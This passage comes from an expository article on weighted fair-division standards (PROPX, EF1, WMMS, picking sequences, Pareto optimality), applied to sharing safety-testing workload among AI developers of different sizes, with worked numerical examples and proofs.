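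Retirement is permanent, so i was active whenever j received a test. If i's cost for that test had been lower than j's, i would have received it instead.

Now suppose that every developer retires, and let i be the last to do so. Since i was active until it received its final test, the inequality holds for everyone else's bundle. Adding up what all the assigned tests would cost i gives

c_i(X_1) + ... + c_i(X_n) ≥ c_1(X_1) + ... + c_n(X_n) > 100 × (s_1 + ... + s_n) = 100.

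The middle step holds because every retired developer has exceeded its limit, which is 100 times its share. But all the tests together cost developer i exactly 100, so the tests assigned so far cost it at most 100. This contradiction means at least one developer remains active to the end and finishes within its limit.

In the running example, A is active throughout. C's test would cost A 30, compared with 22 for C, and B's tests would cost A 32, compared with 25 for B. A's own testing costs it 38, so the total cost to A would be 100.

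The proof needs normalised costs. Suppose two developers have equal shares of five tests. The tests cost the first developer 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and cost the second 20 each, so their limits are 5 and 50. Without rescaling, the first developer is cheaper for the first test, takes it at a cost of 6 and retires. The second takes three tests at a cost of 60 and retires too, leaving one test unassigned. If each developer's costs are rescaled to total 100, the first developer's become 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10, and the second's stay the same. The second developer now takes the first test at a cost of 20, and the first takes the other four at a cost of 40, so both stay within their limits of 50.

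The algorithm is also fast. For each test, it only has to find the cheapest active developer, so its running time is proportional to the number of tests times the number of developers.

### When developers rank the tests differently

A company that specialises in biology may find a virus study easy and a hacking test hard, while a security company finds the opposite, so no single ranking of the tests from hardest to easiest fits every company. Li and colleagues first convert the problem into an identically ordered instance, in which every company ranks the tests the same way. They then solve that instance and use the solution to assign the real tests.

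The method first lists each developer's costs from highest to lowest, ignoring which test each cost belongs to. It then creates m imaginary tests. The first costs each developer as much as its most costly real test, the second as much as its second most costly, and so on. All developers rank the imaginary tests in the same order, so bid-and-take can assign them.

The developers then choose real tests, working backwards from the last imaginary test to the first. At each step, the developer holding that imaginary test picks the remaining real test that is least burdensome for it. Each developer ends up with as many real tests as it had imaginary ones.

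For example, suppose C's costs for t1 and t6 are swapped, so that t1 is its easiest test at 10 and t6 its hardest at 22, and all other costs are unchanged. C's costs from highest to lowest are still 22, 20, 18, 16, 14 and 10, so bid-and-take assigns the imaginary tests just as it assigned the real ones above. A holds the last two imaginary tests, so it picks first and takes t6 and t5. B then takes t4 and t3, and A takes t2. That leaves t1 for C, which now costs it 10 instead of 22. A's total cost is 38 and B's is 25, and all three developers are within their limits.

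A developer's real test never adds more to its load than the imaginary test it replaces. When the developer holding the j-th imaginary test picks, m − j real tests have been taken. At least m − j + 1 real tests, those from the j-th to the last on the developer's own list, would add no more to its load than the imaginary one, so at least one of them is still available. If any real test is then removed from the developer's share, its remaining load is no greater than it would have been after removing the corresponding imaginary test, and that load was within its limit. The real allocation is therefore also weighted PROPX.

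The bidding requires the developers' actual costs. Rankings alone would not be enough, because there may be no allocation that is weighted PROPX for every set of costs consistent with them, as Prakash H.V. and Nimbhorkar (2023) show in *Weighted Proportional Allocations of Indivisible Goods and Chores*.

### Whether a fair allocation can avoid waste

An allocation that is not Pareto optimal is wasteful. The bid-and-take allocation in the running example is Pareto optimal, since checking the possible reassignments shows that none lowers one developer's cost without raising another's.

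In other cases bid-and-take does produce waste. Aziz, Li and colleagues give an example with two developers that have equal shares. Six tests cost the first developer 26, 26, 12, 12, 12 and 12, and the second 27, 27, 22, 22, 1 and 1. The first developer takes both large tests at a cost of 52 and retires, and the second does the other four at a cost of 46. If they exchanged one large test for the two that cost the second developer 22 each, the first developer's cost would fall to 50 and the second's to 29. Both would then be within their limits of 50.

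A weighted PROP1 allocation without waste always exists. To find one, Aziz, Moulin and Sandomirskiy first treat the tests as divisible and split each one according to the developers' shares, which puts every developer exactly at its limit. Then they trade fractions of tests between developers until no further trade could help one without hurting another. Finally, they give each test that is still split to one of the developers sharing it, so that no developer takes on the rest of more than one test. Removing that one test brings the developer back within its limit, so the result is weighted PROP1.

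In the running example, such trading can end with only t1 split. A does t2, t5, t6 and 6/11 of t1, at a cost of about 54. C does the other 5/11 of t1, at a cost of 10, and B does t3 and t4, at a cost of 25. One developer must then do all of t1. Giving it to C reproduces the bid-and-take allocation. Giving it to A leaves C with no tests and raises A's cost to 68. That allocation is weighted PROP1, because without t1 A's cost would be 38, which is within its proportional share. It is not weighted PROPX, because without t6, A's smallest test, its cost would still be 63, which is above that share.

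Rounding in this way cannot work for PROPX in general, because it produces allocations that no trade can improve, even a trade of fractions of tests, and sometimes no such allocation satisfies PROPX. Aziz, Li and colleagues give an example with two developers who have equal shares. Three tests cost the first developer 10, 70 and 20, and the second 20, 70 and 10. Unless each developer does the test that costs it 10, both could gain by trading fractions of tests. But whoever also does the large test still bears 70 after the small one is removed, which is over the limit of 50.

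There is a solution with whole tests, in which the first developer does the large test alone, at a cost of 70, and the second does the other two, at a cost of 30. Both would gain if the first took over the test that costs it 10 and the second did a fifth of the large test in return, since their costs would fall to 66 and 24. But they can't make that trade if the large test can't be split.

Another approach would be to start with a PROPX allocation and keep making trades that help somebody and hurt nobody. Aziz, Li and colleagues show that this can end in an allocation that isn't PROPX. In their example, four tests cost one developer 32, 27, 11 and 30, and the other 13, 5, 38 and 44. Their shares are equal, so both limits are 50. Initially, the first developer does the second and third tests, at a cost of 38, and the other does the first and fourth, at a cost of 57. This is PROPX, because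 without the test that costs it 13, the second developer's cost is 44. They then trade so that the first developer does only the fourth test and the second does the other three. Their costs fall to 30 and 56, but without its smallest test the second developer's cost is still 51, so the new allocation isn't PROPX.

Only one reassignment helps either developer without hurting the other. It gives the fourth test to the first developer, whose cost falls to 30, and the rest to the second, whose cost falls to 56. The smallest test the second developer now has costs it only 5, and removing that test would still leave it with a cost of 51, just above its limit. Starting afresh would have been better here, because an efficient and exactly proportional allocation exists. It gives the third and fourth tests to the first developer, at a cost of 41, and the first two to the second developer, at a cost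 of 18.

It can also be hard to tell whether an allocation is wasteful. Aziz, Li and colleagues show that, even with two developers, this is in general as hard as problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A computer can check all 729 ways to divide six tests among three developers, but there are about 2 × 10^23 ways to divide 30 tests among six developers, which is too many to check one by one.

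### Why weighted PROPX can force waste

These difficulties left open whether an allocation that is both weighted PROPX and Pareto optimal always exists. Aziz, Li and colleagues found cases where none does, but only by letting some tests cost a developer nothing. Suppose two developers have equal shares, and three tests cost the first 0, 10 and 90, and the second 10, 0 and 90. Pareto optimality requires each developer to do the test that costs it nothing. One of them must also do the large test, and removing its free test still leaves it with a cost of 90, which exceeds its proportional share of 50.

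This example works only because the standard also considers removing tests that cost the developer nothing. If it considered only tests that cost the developer something, the large test would be the only one to remove, and the developer would meet the standard. The researchers therefore asked whether the conflict also arises when every test costs every developer something.

In August 2026, Aziz and Li showed that it does, even with two developers and four tests. They disclose that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 discovered the central counterexamples, which they then refined and checked. In their two-developer case, with the developers relabelled D and E and the tests u1 to u4, the costs are:

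| Developer | Share | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 | All tests | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.3 | 12 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 33 | 9.9 |
| E | 0.7 | 11 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 24 | 16.8 |

The costs are not scaled to the same total, which makes no difference to whether an allocation is weighted PROPX.

D can do at most one test. Apart from u2, every test costs D more than 9.9, and any two tests include at least one of these. Removing the other test would leave D above its limit. So there are only five possibilities to check:

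| D does | E does | E's cost without its smallest test |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | u1, u2, u3, u4 | 23 |
| u1 | u2, u3, u4 | 12 |
| u2 | u1, u3, u4 | 17 |
| u3 | u1, u2, u4 | 17 |
| u4 | u1, u2, u3 | 17 |

E's limit is 16.8, so D must do u1 and E must do the rest. This is the only weighted PROPX allocation, and under it D bears 12 and E bears 13. It is wasteful, because D would bear only 11 and E only 12 if D did u2 and u4 while E did u1 and u3.

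The better allocation just fails to be weighted PROPX. D's smaller test, u2, adds 1 to its load, and without it D would bear 10, which is 0.1 above its limit. In the fair allocation D bears more, but its work is a single test, so none of it counts toward the limit. The conflict arises because weighted PROPX depends on both the size of a load and how it divides into tests. Requiring weighted PROPX here would give both developers more work without benefiting either.

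### Nearly equal shares

One might suspect that the conflict comes from D and E having such different shares. Aziz and Li show that for any number of developers from three upwards, it can occur with shares as close to equal as one likes. The following numbers, for three developers called F, G and H, meet the conditions of their proof:

| Developer | Share | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | All tests | Limit |
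|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.32 | 33.5 | 0.5 | 33 | 33 | 100 | 32 |
| G | 0.32 | 33.5 | 33 | 0.5 | 33 | 100 | 32 |
| H | 0.36 | 37 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 100 | 36 |

F can do one test very cheaply, but each of the others costs more than F's limit. F can therefore do only one test, and the same is true of G. That leaves at least two for H. H cannot combine v1 with another test, because removing the other would leave 37. It also cannot do v2, v3 and v4 together, because removing one would leave 42. So H does exactly two of those three tests, at a cost of 42, and either F or G does v1.

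Suppose F does v1, at a cost of 33.5. The developers could instead give v1 to H, v2 and v4 to F, and v3 to G. H's cost would fall from 42 to 37, F's would stay at 33.5, and G's would be 0.5, the lowest possible for any test. If G does v1 instead, the same argument works with F and G swapped. Every weighted PROPX allocation is therefore wasteful. The better allocation again fails weighted PROPX only because of how the work divides into tests. F's cost is 33.5 in both allocations, but in the second it does two tests, and removing the smaller one leaves 33, still above its proportional share.

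As the shares approach equality, the cost of F's and G's cheap tests in this construction has to approach zero, so it cannot produce an example with exactly equal shares and positive costs. As of December 2026, it still appears to be an open question whether an allocation that is both PROPX and Pareto optimal always exists under equal shares and positive costs when there are three or more developers and more tests than developers.

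For two developers with equal shares, Aziz, Li and colleagues proved that the answer is yes. Their method minimizes the larger of the two developers' costs, then breaks ties by minimizing the smaller. It can fail with three developers. In their example, four tests cost the first developer 34, 5, 31 and 30, the second 40, 40, 9 and 11, and the third 40, 40, 11 and 9. The method gives the first two tests to the first developer, at a cost of 39. Removing the test that costs 5 would still leave that developer with 34, above its limit of 33⅓.

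That doesn't answer the open question, because another allocation of the same tests is PROPX and no reassignment would help one developer without hurting another. It gives the first developer the second test, the second developer the first test, and the third developer the other two, at costs of 5, 40 and 20 respectively.

The conflict also cannot occur in very small problems. Aziz and Li prove that if there are no more tests than developers, some allocation is always both weighted PROPX and Pareto optimal, and the same holds for two developers with three tests. In the first case, giving each developer at most one test always satisfies weighted PROPX, and the best of those allocations are also Pareto optimal. A real testing pool would probably have more tests than members, so it could not rely on this result.

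Weighted EF1, which compares developers' loads with one another, does not have this conflict. Mahara (2025), in *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores*, proved that when shares are equal, some allocation always satisfies weighted EF1 without waste. Aziz and Li report that Mahara later extended the result to unequal shares.

The conflict between weighted PROPX and Pareto optimality is probably less serious for developers than it sounds. They could compute a weighted PROPX allocation and then accept any reassignment that hurts nobody, even if the result no longer satisfies weighted PROPX. No developer would bear more than it would have under the original allocation, so none would have a reason to object to its burden. They might miss some of these reassignments, because waste can be hard to detect.

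Developers could also avoid the conflict by classifying every test as small or large for each developer and using the same two cost figures for everyone. Aziz, Li and colleagues show that an allocation is then wasteful only if some developers could pass tests around in a circle, one for one, so that somebody gains and nobody loses. These exchanges preserve weighted PROPX because each developer keeps the same number of tests and never gets a more costly one in return. A computer can quickly find and make these exchanges until no waste remains. But the classification ignores real differences in cost, so an allocation with no waste under the two figures may still be wasteful under the developers' true costs.

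## Comparing developers' loads and taking turns

Weighted PROP1 and weighted PROPX compare a developer's load only with its own limit, not with other developers' loads. Suppose two developers have equal shares, and three tests carry loads of 49, 49 and 2 for either developer. If one developer does both large tests and the other does the small one, the first has a load of 98 and the second has a load of 2. The allocation still satisfies PROPX, because removing either large test leaves the first developer with 49, just under its limit of 50. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2023), in *Weighted EF1 Allocations for Indivisible Chores*, use a similar case to show that a proportional standard doesn't limit the gap between two developers' loads.

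### Load per unit of obligation

An allocation is weighted envy-free if, for every two developers i and j,

c_i(X_i) / s_i ≤ c_i(X_j) / s_j.

Each side is a load divided by an obligation share. If the inequality fails, developer i "envies" j, which means only that i considers j's load too light, given their shares. As with weighted proportionality, both sides use developer i's own costs. For example, A's share is twice B's, so A envies B only if A's tests cost A more than twice what B's tests would cost A.

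When there is only one test, whoever does it envies everyone else. Weighted EF1 therefore lets developer i leave out one of its own tests. If i does any tests, there must be a test t in X_i such that, for every other developer j,

(c_i(X_i) − c_i(t)) / s_i ≤ c_i(X_j) / s_j.

Every weighted EF1 allocation of chores is also weighted PROP1. To prove this, Wu and colleagues multiply both sides by s_j and add up the inequalities for all developers. The shares sum to 1 and the bundles together make up M, so the result is

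(c_i(X_i) − c_i(t)) / s_i ≤ c_i(M),

which is weighted PROP1 once both sides are multiplied by s_i. The converse is false, as the example with costs of 49, 49 and 2 shows.

Surprisingly, the allocation that came closest to exact proportionality in the running example fails weighted EF1. It gave t1, t2 and t5 to A, t3 and t4 to B, and t6 to C. Without t1, A still bears 33, or 55 per unit of obligation. C's only test would cost A 5, or 50 per unit of C's obligation, so A envies C even though C is exactly at its limit measured by its own costs. The bid-and-take allocation, which gives the largest test to C, passes.

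C can still do t6 alone under weighted EF1, but A and B have to divide the other tests differently. For example, A could do t1, t3 and t5 at a cost of 58, and B could do t2 and t4 at a cost of 36.

### Identical tests and parliamentary seats

The effect of shares is easiest to see when all the tests take the same amount of work, so that only the number each developer does matters. Dividing the tests is then an apportionment problem, like allocating parliamentary seats. A developer's quota is its share times the number of tests, and the difficulty is deciding how to round the quotas to whole numbers.

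Three classic methods are named after the American politicians John Quincy Adams, Daniel Webster and Thomas Jefferson. Each multiplies all the shares by a common number and rounds the results, adjusting the common number until the rounded figures add up to the required total. Adams's method rounds up, Webster's rounds to the nearest whole number, and Jefferson's rounds down. The table applies them to ten tests and four developers, using common numbers of 8, 10 and 12 respectively.

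| Developer | Share | Quota | Adams | Webster | Jefferson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.72 | 7.2 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| K | 0.17 | 1.7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| L | 0.07 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| M | 0.04 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If these developers were parties competing for seats, M would want Adams's method, which gives it a tenth of the seats for 4 per cent of the vote. But when the method allocates tests, M has to do a tenth of them, two and a half times its quota, while J falls more than one test short of its quota. Jefferson's method, which disadvantages small parties in elections, exempts both L and M from testing.

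Weighted EF1 leads to Adams's method. If developer i does k_i tests, the condition becomes

(k_i − 1) / s_i ≤ k_j / s_j.

The condition for seats is the same, except that the removed item comes from the party i envies rather than from i. So a formula that protects small parties when dividing seats burdens small developers when dividing tests.

The inequality also means that no developer may do two or more tests while another does none. This holds even when the tests differ, provided every test is some burden to every developer. So when there are more tests than developers, weighted EF1 requires every developer to do at least one, however small its share.

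### One very large developer and nine small ones

This can produce results that few people would call fair. Suppose there are ten identical tests and ten developers, nine with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 100. The large developer's share is 100/109, or about 92 per cent, so its quota is about 9.17 tests. Each small developer's quota is about 0.09.

If any small developer did nothing, one of the other nine would have to do at least two tests, which would violate weighted EF1. So each developer must do exactly one test. The large developer does 10 per cent of the work, and each small developer does about eleven times its quota.

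Giving all ten tests to the large developer seems far more reasonable. The large developer would then exceed its quota by less than one test, so removing one would bring it back under, and the allocation satisfies weighted PROP1. It fails weighted EF1 because the large developer still has nine tests after removing one, while the others have none. However, weighted PROP1 doesn't require this allocation. Giving each developer one test also satisfies it, since a developer with a single test always passes.

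Chakraborty, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong (2021), in *Weighted Fairness Notions for Indivisible Items Revisited*, offer a way to soften weighted EF1. Their work concerns goods, but Wu and colleagues extended the idea to chores. Instead of removing a whole test from developer i's load, it removes a fraction x of the test and adds the remaining fraction, 1 − x, to developer j's load:

(c_i(X_i) − x × c_i(t)) / s_i ≤ (c_i(X_j) + (1 − x) × c_i(t)) / s_j.

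Setting x to 1 gives weighted EF1. Reducing x helps small developers, because adding part of a test to a small developer's load greatly increases its load per unit of obligation, which gives a large developer less reason to envy it. With goods, by contrast, a higher x protects the parties with small entitlements. For identical tests, x = 1 corresponds to Adams's method, x = 1/2 to Webster's and x = 0 to Jefferson's.

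In the case with ten developers, setting x to 1/2 reverses the result. The large developer can do all ten tests, since (10 − 0.5)/100 = 0.095 is less than 0.5/1. No small developer can do any, because its figure would be 0.5 and the large developer's could be at most 0.095. Values of x closer to 1 give results in between. At x = 0.95, for example, the large developer does five tests and five of the small ones do one each.

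Like weighted EF1, the softer standards can always be met. Wu and colleagues prove that for every x from 0 to 1, some allocation of chores meets the standard. But developers have to choose a value of x, because no allocation in the ten-developer case works for both x = 1 and x = 1/2. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that for any two values of x, there is a case with identical goods in which no allocation works for both. This also applies to tests, because the condition is the same for identical chores.

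Chakraborty and colleagues show that x = 1 never gives any party more than its quota rounded up, and x = 0 never gives any party less than its quota rounded down, but no value of x guarantees both. In the table, Adams's method breaks the lower bound by giving J six tests when its quota is 7.2. Chakraborty and colleagues favour x = 1/2, which corresponds to Webster's method, as a natural middle ground, partly because Webster's is the only unbiased method under several definitions of bias. Setting x = 1/2 is probably a better default than weighted EF1 for a testing pool whose members differ greatly in size.

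### Taking turns when tests differ

Some tests take more work than others, so the number of tests a developer does is a poor measure of its load. A simple way to divide the tests is to let developers take turns choosing. If their shares are equal, they can go round in a fixed order, each picking the remaining test that would be the least work for it. The resulting division is envy-free up to one item (EF1), meaning that no developer would prefer another's tests once one test is removed from its own set.

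When developers have unequal shares, some must take more turns than others. For goods, the usual rule gives the next turn to whoever has taken the fewest turns relative to their share, as *Asymptotic Analysis of Weighted Fair Division* (2025) sets out. A party with twice the share therefore gets about twice as many turns.

The same order can fail for chores. Wu and colleagues give an example with two developers, whose shares are 0.3 and 0.7, and three tests, whose loads are 1, 50 and 50 for either developer. Both ratios start at zero. If the smaller developer wins the tie, it picks the test with a load of 1. The larger developer then has the lower ratio for the next two turns, so it has to take both large tests. Even without one of them, it bears a load of 50, which is about 71 when divided by its share, compared with about 3 for the smaller developer.

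The order of turns matters more when dividing chores, such as safety tests, than when dividing goods. The last goods left are ones nobody much wants, so it matters little who gets them, but the developers who pick last have to run the most burdensome tests.

Wu and colleagues solve this by working out the picking sequence as they would for goods, then reversing it. In their example, the larger developer now picks first and second, taking the small test and one large test, and the smaller developer takes the other large test. Li and colleagues had already shown how to reach weighted EF1 when all developers rank the tests in the same order, but the reversed sequence reaches it whenever each developer's total load is the sum of its loads from the individual tests.

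In the running example, A, B and C start level, and alphabetical order breaks ties. The rule for goods gives the order A, B, C, A, A, B, so the developers pick in the order B, A, A, C, B, A:

| Turn | Developer | Test picked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | t6 | 6 |
| 2 | A | t5 | 8 |
| 3 | A | t4 | 12 |
| 4 | C | t3 | 18 |
| 5 | B | t2 | 26 |
| 6 | A | t1 | 30 |

A bears 50, B 32 and C 18. B is slightly over its limit of 30, and C is well over its limit of 10, though C bears less than the 22 it bore under bid-and-take.

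We can see why the method works by drawing each developer's tests as a row of bars, with its last and most costly pick on the left. Each bar's height is the test's cost and its width is 1 divided by the developer's share, so the bars' total area is the developer's load per unit of obligation. To compare developer i with developer j, we use i's costs for both rows, remove i's leftmost bar, and slide the rest of i's bars to the left.

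Every part of i's row now lies opposite a test that j picked after i picked its own, because the rule for goods gave i another turn only when j's row was already at least as long as i's. Since j's test was still available when i chose, i would have found it at least as burdensome as the one it took. So i's remaining bars are never higher than j's, and their area is no greater.

For example, without t2, B has only t6, whose bar is 3.33 wide. The bars for A's t1 and t4, each 1.67 wide, are opposite it. B's load would be 34 from t1 and 10 from t4, compared with 6 from t6.

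When developers take turns choosing tests, they never have to reveal how much work each test would take, since each only has to know which remaining test is easiest for it. This is a practical advantage over bid-and-take, which requires those estimates. Companies may well be reluctant to tell competitors how many staff-weeks a hacking test would take them.

Wu and colleagues prove that an order of turns that depends only on the shares guarantees weighted EF1 only if it matches theirs, except in how it breaks ties. Hajiaghayi, Springer and Yami (2023) independently proposed a different order in *Almost Envy-Free Allocations of Indivisible Goods or Chores with Entitlements*. Their algorithm gives developers turns roughly in proportion to their shares until the number of remaining tests equals the number of developers, and then each developer takes one.

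As printed, this algorithm can fail. Suppose the shares are again 0.3 and 0.7, and five tests cost each developer 1, 1, 50, 50 and 50. The larger developer takes the two small tests, the smaller developer takes a large one, and then each takes one of the two that remain. The smaller developer bears a total cost of 100 and the larger bears 52. Even if one of the smaller developer's tests is removed, it bears about 167 per unit of obligation, compared with about 74 for the larger developer.

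The reversed method also works for the softer standards. For x = 1/2, each developer's count goes up by half a turn before being divided by the developer's share. In the running example, with ties again broken alphabetically, the developers then pick in the order C, B, A, A, B, A. C takes t6, which brings its load to its limit of 10. B takes t5 and t2, for a load of 35, and A takes t4, t3 and t1, for a load of 62. The change lowers C's load by 8 and raises A's by 12 and B's by 3.

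### Methods that fail with unequal shares

Developers with equal shares can also reach EF1 by trading whole bundles. If A prefers B's tests, B prefers C's and C prefers A's, they can pass their bundles around this "envy cycle" and all be better off. An algorithm can hand out tests one at a time and remove such cycles as they appear.

When shares are unequal, two developers can envy each other without both wanting to trade. Suppose a large developer has a share of 0.8 and a small one has 0.2. The large developer's tests cost it 90 and would cost the small one 75, while the small developer's tests cost it 25 and would cost the large one 10. Each developer uses its own costs to compare the two loads per unit of share. The large developer bears 112.5 and puts the small one's load at 50, while the small developer bears 125 and puts the large one's load at about 94, so each envies the other. The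 small developer thinks the large one should do more, given its size, but it doesn't want to trade because its cost would triple to 75.

Garg, Murhekar and Qin (2024) point out in *Weighted EF1 and PO Allocations with Few Types of Agents or Chores* that an EF1 allocation among equal copies of the developers, with copies in proportion to each developer's weight, doesn't guarantee weighted EF1 when the copies' tests are combined. Suppose two developers have weights of 2 and 1, and there are two identical tests. If each of the first developer's two copies does one test, the allocation is EF1 for the copies, because each copy can leave out its only test. When the copies are combined, the first developer has two tests and can leave out only one, while the other developer has none.

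Developers might also want something stricter than weighted EF1. Weighted EFX requires that envy disappear whichever test a developer removes, even the smallest. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that this can be impossible with just two or three developers. The following numbers, adapted from their construction, are an example:

| Developer | Share | w1 | w2 | w3 | w4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.55 | 1 | 10 | 16 | 16 |
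| Q | 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

Q cannot combine w3 or w4 with any other test. After removing its smallest test it would still bear at least 20, or 44 per unit of obligation, while P's tests would cost Q at most 21, or 38 per unit. That leaves two possibilities:

- If Q does w1 and w2, P has to do w3 and w4. Without one of them P bears 16, or 29 per unit of obligation, while Q's tests would cost it 11, or 24 per unit.
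- If Q does one test or none, P does at least three. Without its smallest test P bears at least 26, or 47 per unit, while Q's work would cost it at most 16, or 36 per unit.

EFX fails less often when developers have equal shares. EFX allocations always exist for two developers, and He and Tao, who found the failures with four or more, also give a fast algorithm for four developers when each developer's cost for each test is one of the same two values. *Polynomial-Time Approximate EFX for Chores via Flow and Matching* (2026) reports that EFX can fail with only three possible costs.

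Researchers have therefore turned to approximations. When developers have equal shares, the tests can always be divided so that, if any one test is removed from a developer's load, the rest is at most twice as burdensome for that developer as any other developer's load would be. Finding such a division quickly is harder, but *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Constant-Factor EFX Allocations of Chores* (2026) gives a fast method if the factor of 2 is relaxed to any factor above 3. These guarantees don't cover unequal shares, so a pool of unequal developers would do better to rely on weighted EF1 or one of its weaker versions.

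### Combining weighted EF1 with Pareto optimality

A picking sequence can be wasteful because it uses only the developers' rankings of the tests. Suppose two developers have equal shares, and four tests would cost the first developer 60, 20, 15 and 5, and the second 30, 28, 22 and 20. If they alternate picks and the second developer goes first, the second developer does the second and fourth tests at a cost of 48, and the first developer does the other two at a cost of 75. If the second developer instead did only the first test and the first developer did the rest, their costs would fall to 30 and 40. This allocation avoids the waste and is still EF1.

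When developers have additive costs, some allocation of tests is always both weighted EF1 and Pareto optimal, whatever the number of developers and their shares. Mahara proved this in 2025, after the question had been open for years. Wu and colleagues had already proved it for two developers and for cases where every test has one of two costs. Garg and colleagues added cases with up to three types of developer, where those of one type have the same costs but may have different shares, and cases with two types of test. Weighted PROPX, however, can conflict with Pareto optimality.

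The proof begins by giving each developer a multiplier for its costs. Each test goes to the developer with the lowest multiplied cost for that test, and this cost becomes the test's price. Nobody pays these prices, which are used only in the proof. Any allocation made this way minimises the sum of the multiplied costs, so it is Pareto optimal for the same reason as the efficient allocation.

The next step is to balance the prices. The allocation is weighted EF1 if removing any developer's highest-priced test would leave it with a total price per unit of obligation no larger than any other developer's. This works because a developer's own tests are priced at exactly its multiplied cost, and other developers' tests at no more than that. Replacing prices with the developer's multiplied costs therefore leaves its own load unchanged and can only make the others' loads heavier.

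In the running example, setting every multiplier to 1 produces the efficient allocation, in which C does t1 and t2. C's tests are far from balanced with A's. Raising C's multiplier to 15/11 makes t2 count as 27.3 for C. It counts as 25 for A, so A gets it. C's load of 22 for t1 now counts as 30, which ties with A's load for that test.

If A wins the tie, C has no tests, while A still has several after removing t1. If C wins, the prices of the developers' tests total 38 for A, 25 for B and 30 for C. Without each developer's highest-priced test, the totals are 13, 10 and 0, or about 22, 33 and 0 per unit of obligation. These are all below the lowest full total per unit, which is A's at about 63, so the prices are balanced. This is the bid-and-take allocation, which gives C the largest test, at more than twice C's limit. Mahara's theorem rules out waste, but it doesn't protect small developers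 from large tests.

The hard part is proving that suitable multipliers always exist. Mahara uses the Knaster–Kuratowski–Mazurkiewicz lemma, a result from topology related to the fixed-point theorems economists use to prove that markets have equilibria. The lemma guarantees a set of multipliers at which each developer can avoid price envy if ties are broken in a certain way. But different developers may need ties broken in different ways, so an algorithm has to find a compromise.

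Mahara first changes the costs very slightly so that the ties cannot form a closed loop, which leaves fewer tied tests than developers. The algorithm then moves these tests along chains of developers until the prices are balanced. The number of rounds this takes is at most proportional to the cube of the number of developers. The cost changes are so small that the final allocation also works for the original costs.

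The lemma proves that the multipliers exist but doesn't give a fast way to find them. Mahara gives a method that is fast when the number of developers is fixed. It lists every pattern of who does what that could be efficient and checks each one. For three developers and 30 tests, there are at most about 205,000 patterns, compared with 2 × 10^14 possible allocations. But this bound grows very quickly with the number of developers, and for six developers and 30 tests it is about 4 × 10^26, more than the number of possible allocations. Mahara left open whether there is a method that stays fast as the number of developers grows.

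The theorem also assumes that costs are additive. *Approximate Envy-Freeness and Pareto Optimality Beyond Additivity* (2026) gives a case with two developers in which no allocation is both EF1 and Pareto optimal, because some chores overlap and cost less to do together than separately, as two biology studies that share a laboratory would. Developers could treat such studies as a single test, which would restore additive costs but leave one developer with a larger test.

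## Protecting small developers from large tests

Neither weighted PROPX nor weighted EF1 protects a small developer from a large test if that is the developer's only test. *Constant Weighted Maximin Share Approximations for Chores* (Li, Wang and Xing, 2025) illustrates the problem with two cases, each with two tests and two developers of very different sizes. In the table, the developers' shares are 0.99 and 0.01.

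| Developer | Share | Case 1, first test | Case 1, second test | Case 2, first test | Case 2, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.99 | 99 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Small | 0.01 | 99 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

In the first case, the large developer can do the first test and the small one the second, which matches their shares exactly. If they swap tests, the small developer does 99 per cent of the work, but the allocation still meets both standards.

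In the second case, the large developer should surely do both tests, which would put it only 1 over its limit. Weighted PROPX allows this but does not require it. Weighted EF1 does not let any developer do two tests while another does none, so the small developer must do half the work.

### The weighted maximin share

Haris Aziz, Hau Chan and Bo Li proposed a standard for chores in 2019 that avoids this problem, the weighted maximin share (WMMS). To find developer i's WMMS, suppose that everyone had i's costs, and consider every way of dividing the whole tests. In each division, some developer has the highest load per unit of obligation. Choose the division in which that highest figure is as low as possible, and multiply the figure by i's share:

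WMMS_i = s_i × min over allocations X of (max over developers j of c_i(X_j) / s_j).

An allocation meets the standard if no developer's cost exceeds its WMMS.

In the second case above, the highest figure is 100/0.99, or about 101, if the large developer takes both tests, and 50/0.01, or 5,000, if the small developer takes one. Giving both to the large developer is therefore better, which makes its WMMS 100 and the small developer's about 1.01. A single test is almost 50 times the small developer's WMMS. In the first case, the WMMS values are exactly 99 and 1, and only the sensible allocation meets them.

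This makes WMMS incompatible with weighted EF1 when shares are very unequal. *Weighted Fair Division of Indivisible Mixed Manna* (2026) proves that the conflict remains even if WMMS is relaxed by any fixed factor. With two identical tests, weighted EF1 always gives the small developer one of them, and as its share shrinks, the burden of that test grows without limit relative to its WMMS.

A developer's WMMS is never less than its proportional limit, so a weighted proportional allocation also meets WMMS. WMMS_i is also at most s_i/s_max times what all the tests would cost developer i, because one possible division gives every test to the developer with the largest share, s_max. If the largest share is 0.6, no developer's WMMS can be more than about 1.67 times its proportional limit.

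For the running example, the table shows the best division by each developer's own costs.

| Costs used | Bundle for A | Bundle for B | Bundle for C | That developer's WMMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's | t1, t3, t4: 62 | t2, t6: 30 | t5: 8 | 62 |
| B's | t1, t2: 60 | t3, t5, t6: 30 | t4: 10 | 30 |
| C's | t1, t2, t3: 60 | t4, t5: 30 | t6: 10 | 10 |

The tests divide exactly 60 to 30 to 10 under B's costs and under C's, but not under A's. A's WMMS is therefore slightly above its limit of 60.

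No allocation keeps all three developers within their WMMS values. Every allocation puts some developer at least 3 over its proportional limit, so either A bears at least 63, B at least 33, or C at least 13. Relative to WMMS, the smallest of these excesses is A's at 63, which is less than 2 per cent above its WMMS of 62. This happens in the allocation closest to exact proportionality, which gives t1, t2 and t5 to A, t3 and t4 to B, and t6 to C. Bid-and-take gives t1 to C, which leaves C at 2.2 times its WMMS. The picking sequence for weighted EF1 leaves C at 1.8 times its WMMS.

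### How close two developers can always get

Since exact WMMS can be impossible, researchers look for the smallest factor α such that some allocation always keeps every developer within α times its WMMS. For two developers, Wang, Li and Lu (2024) found in *Improved Approximation of Weighted MMS Fairness for Indivisible Chores* that this factor is exactly (√3 + 1)/2, or about 1.366.

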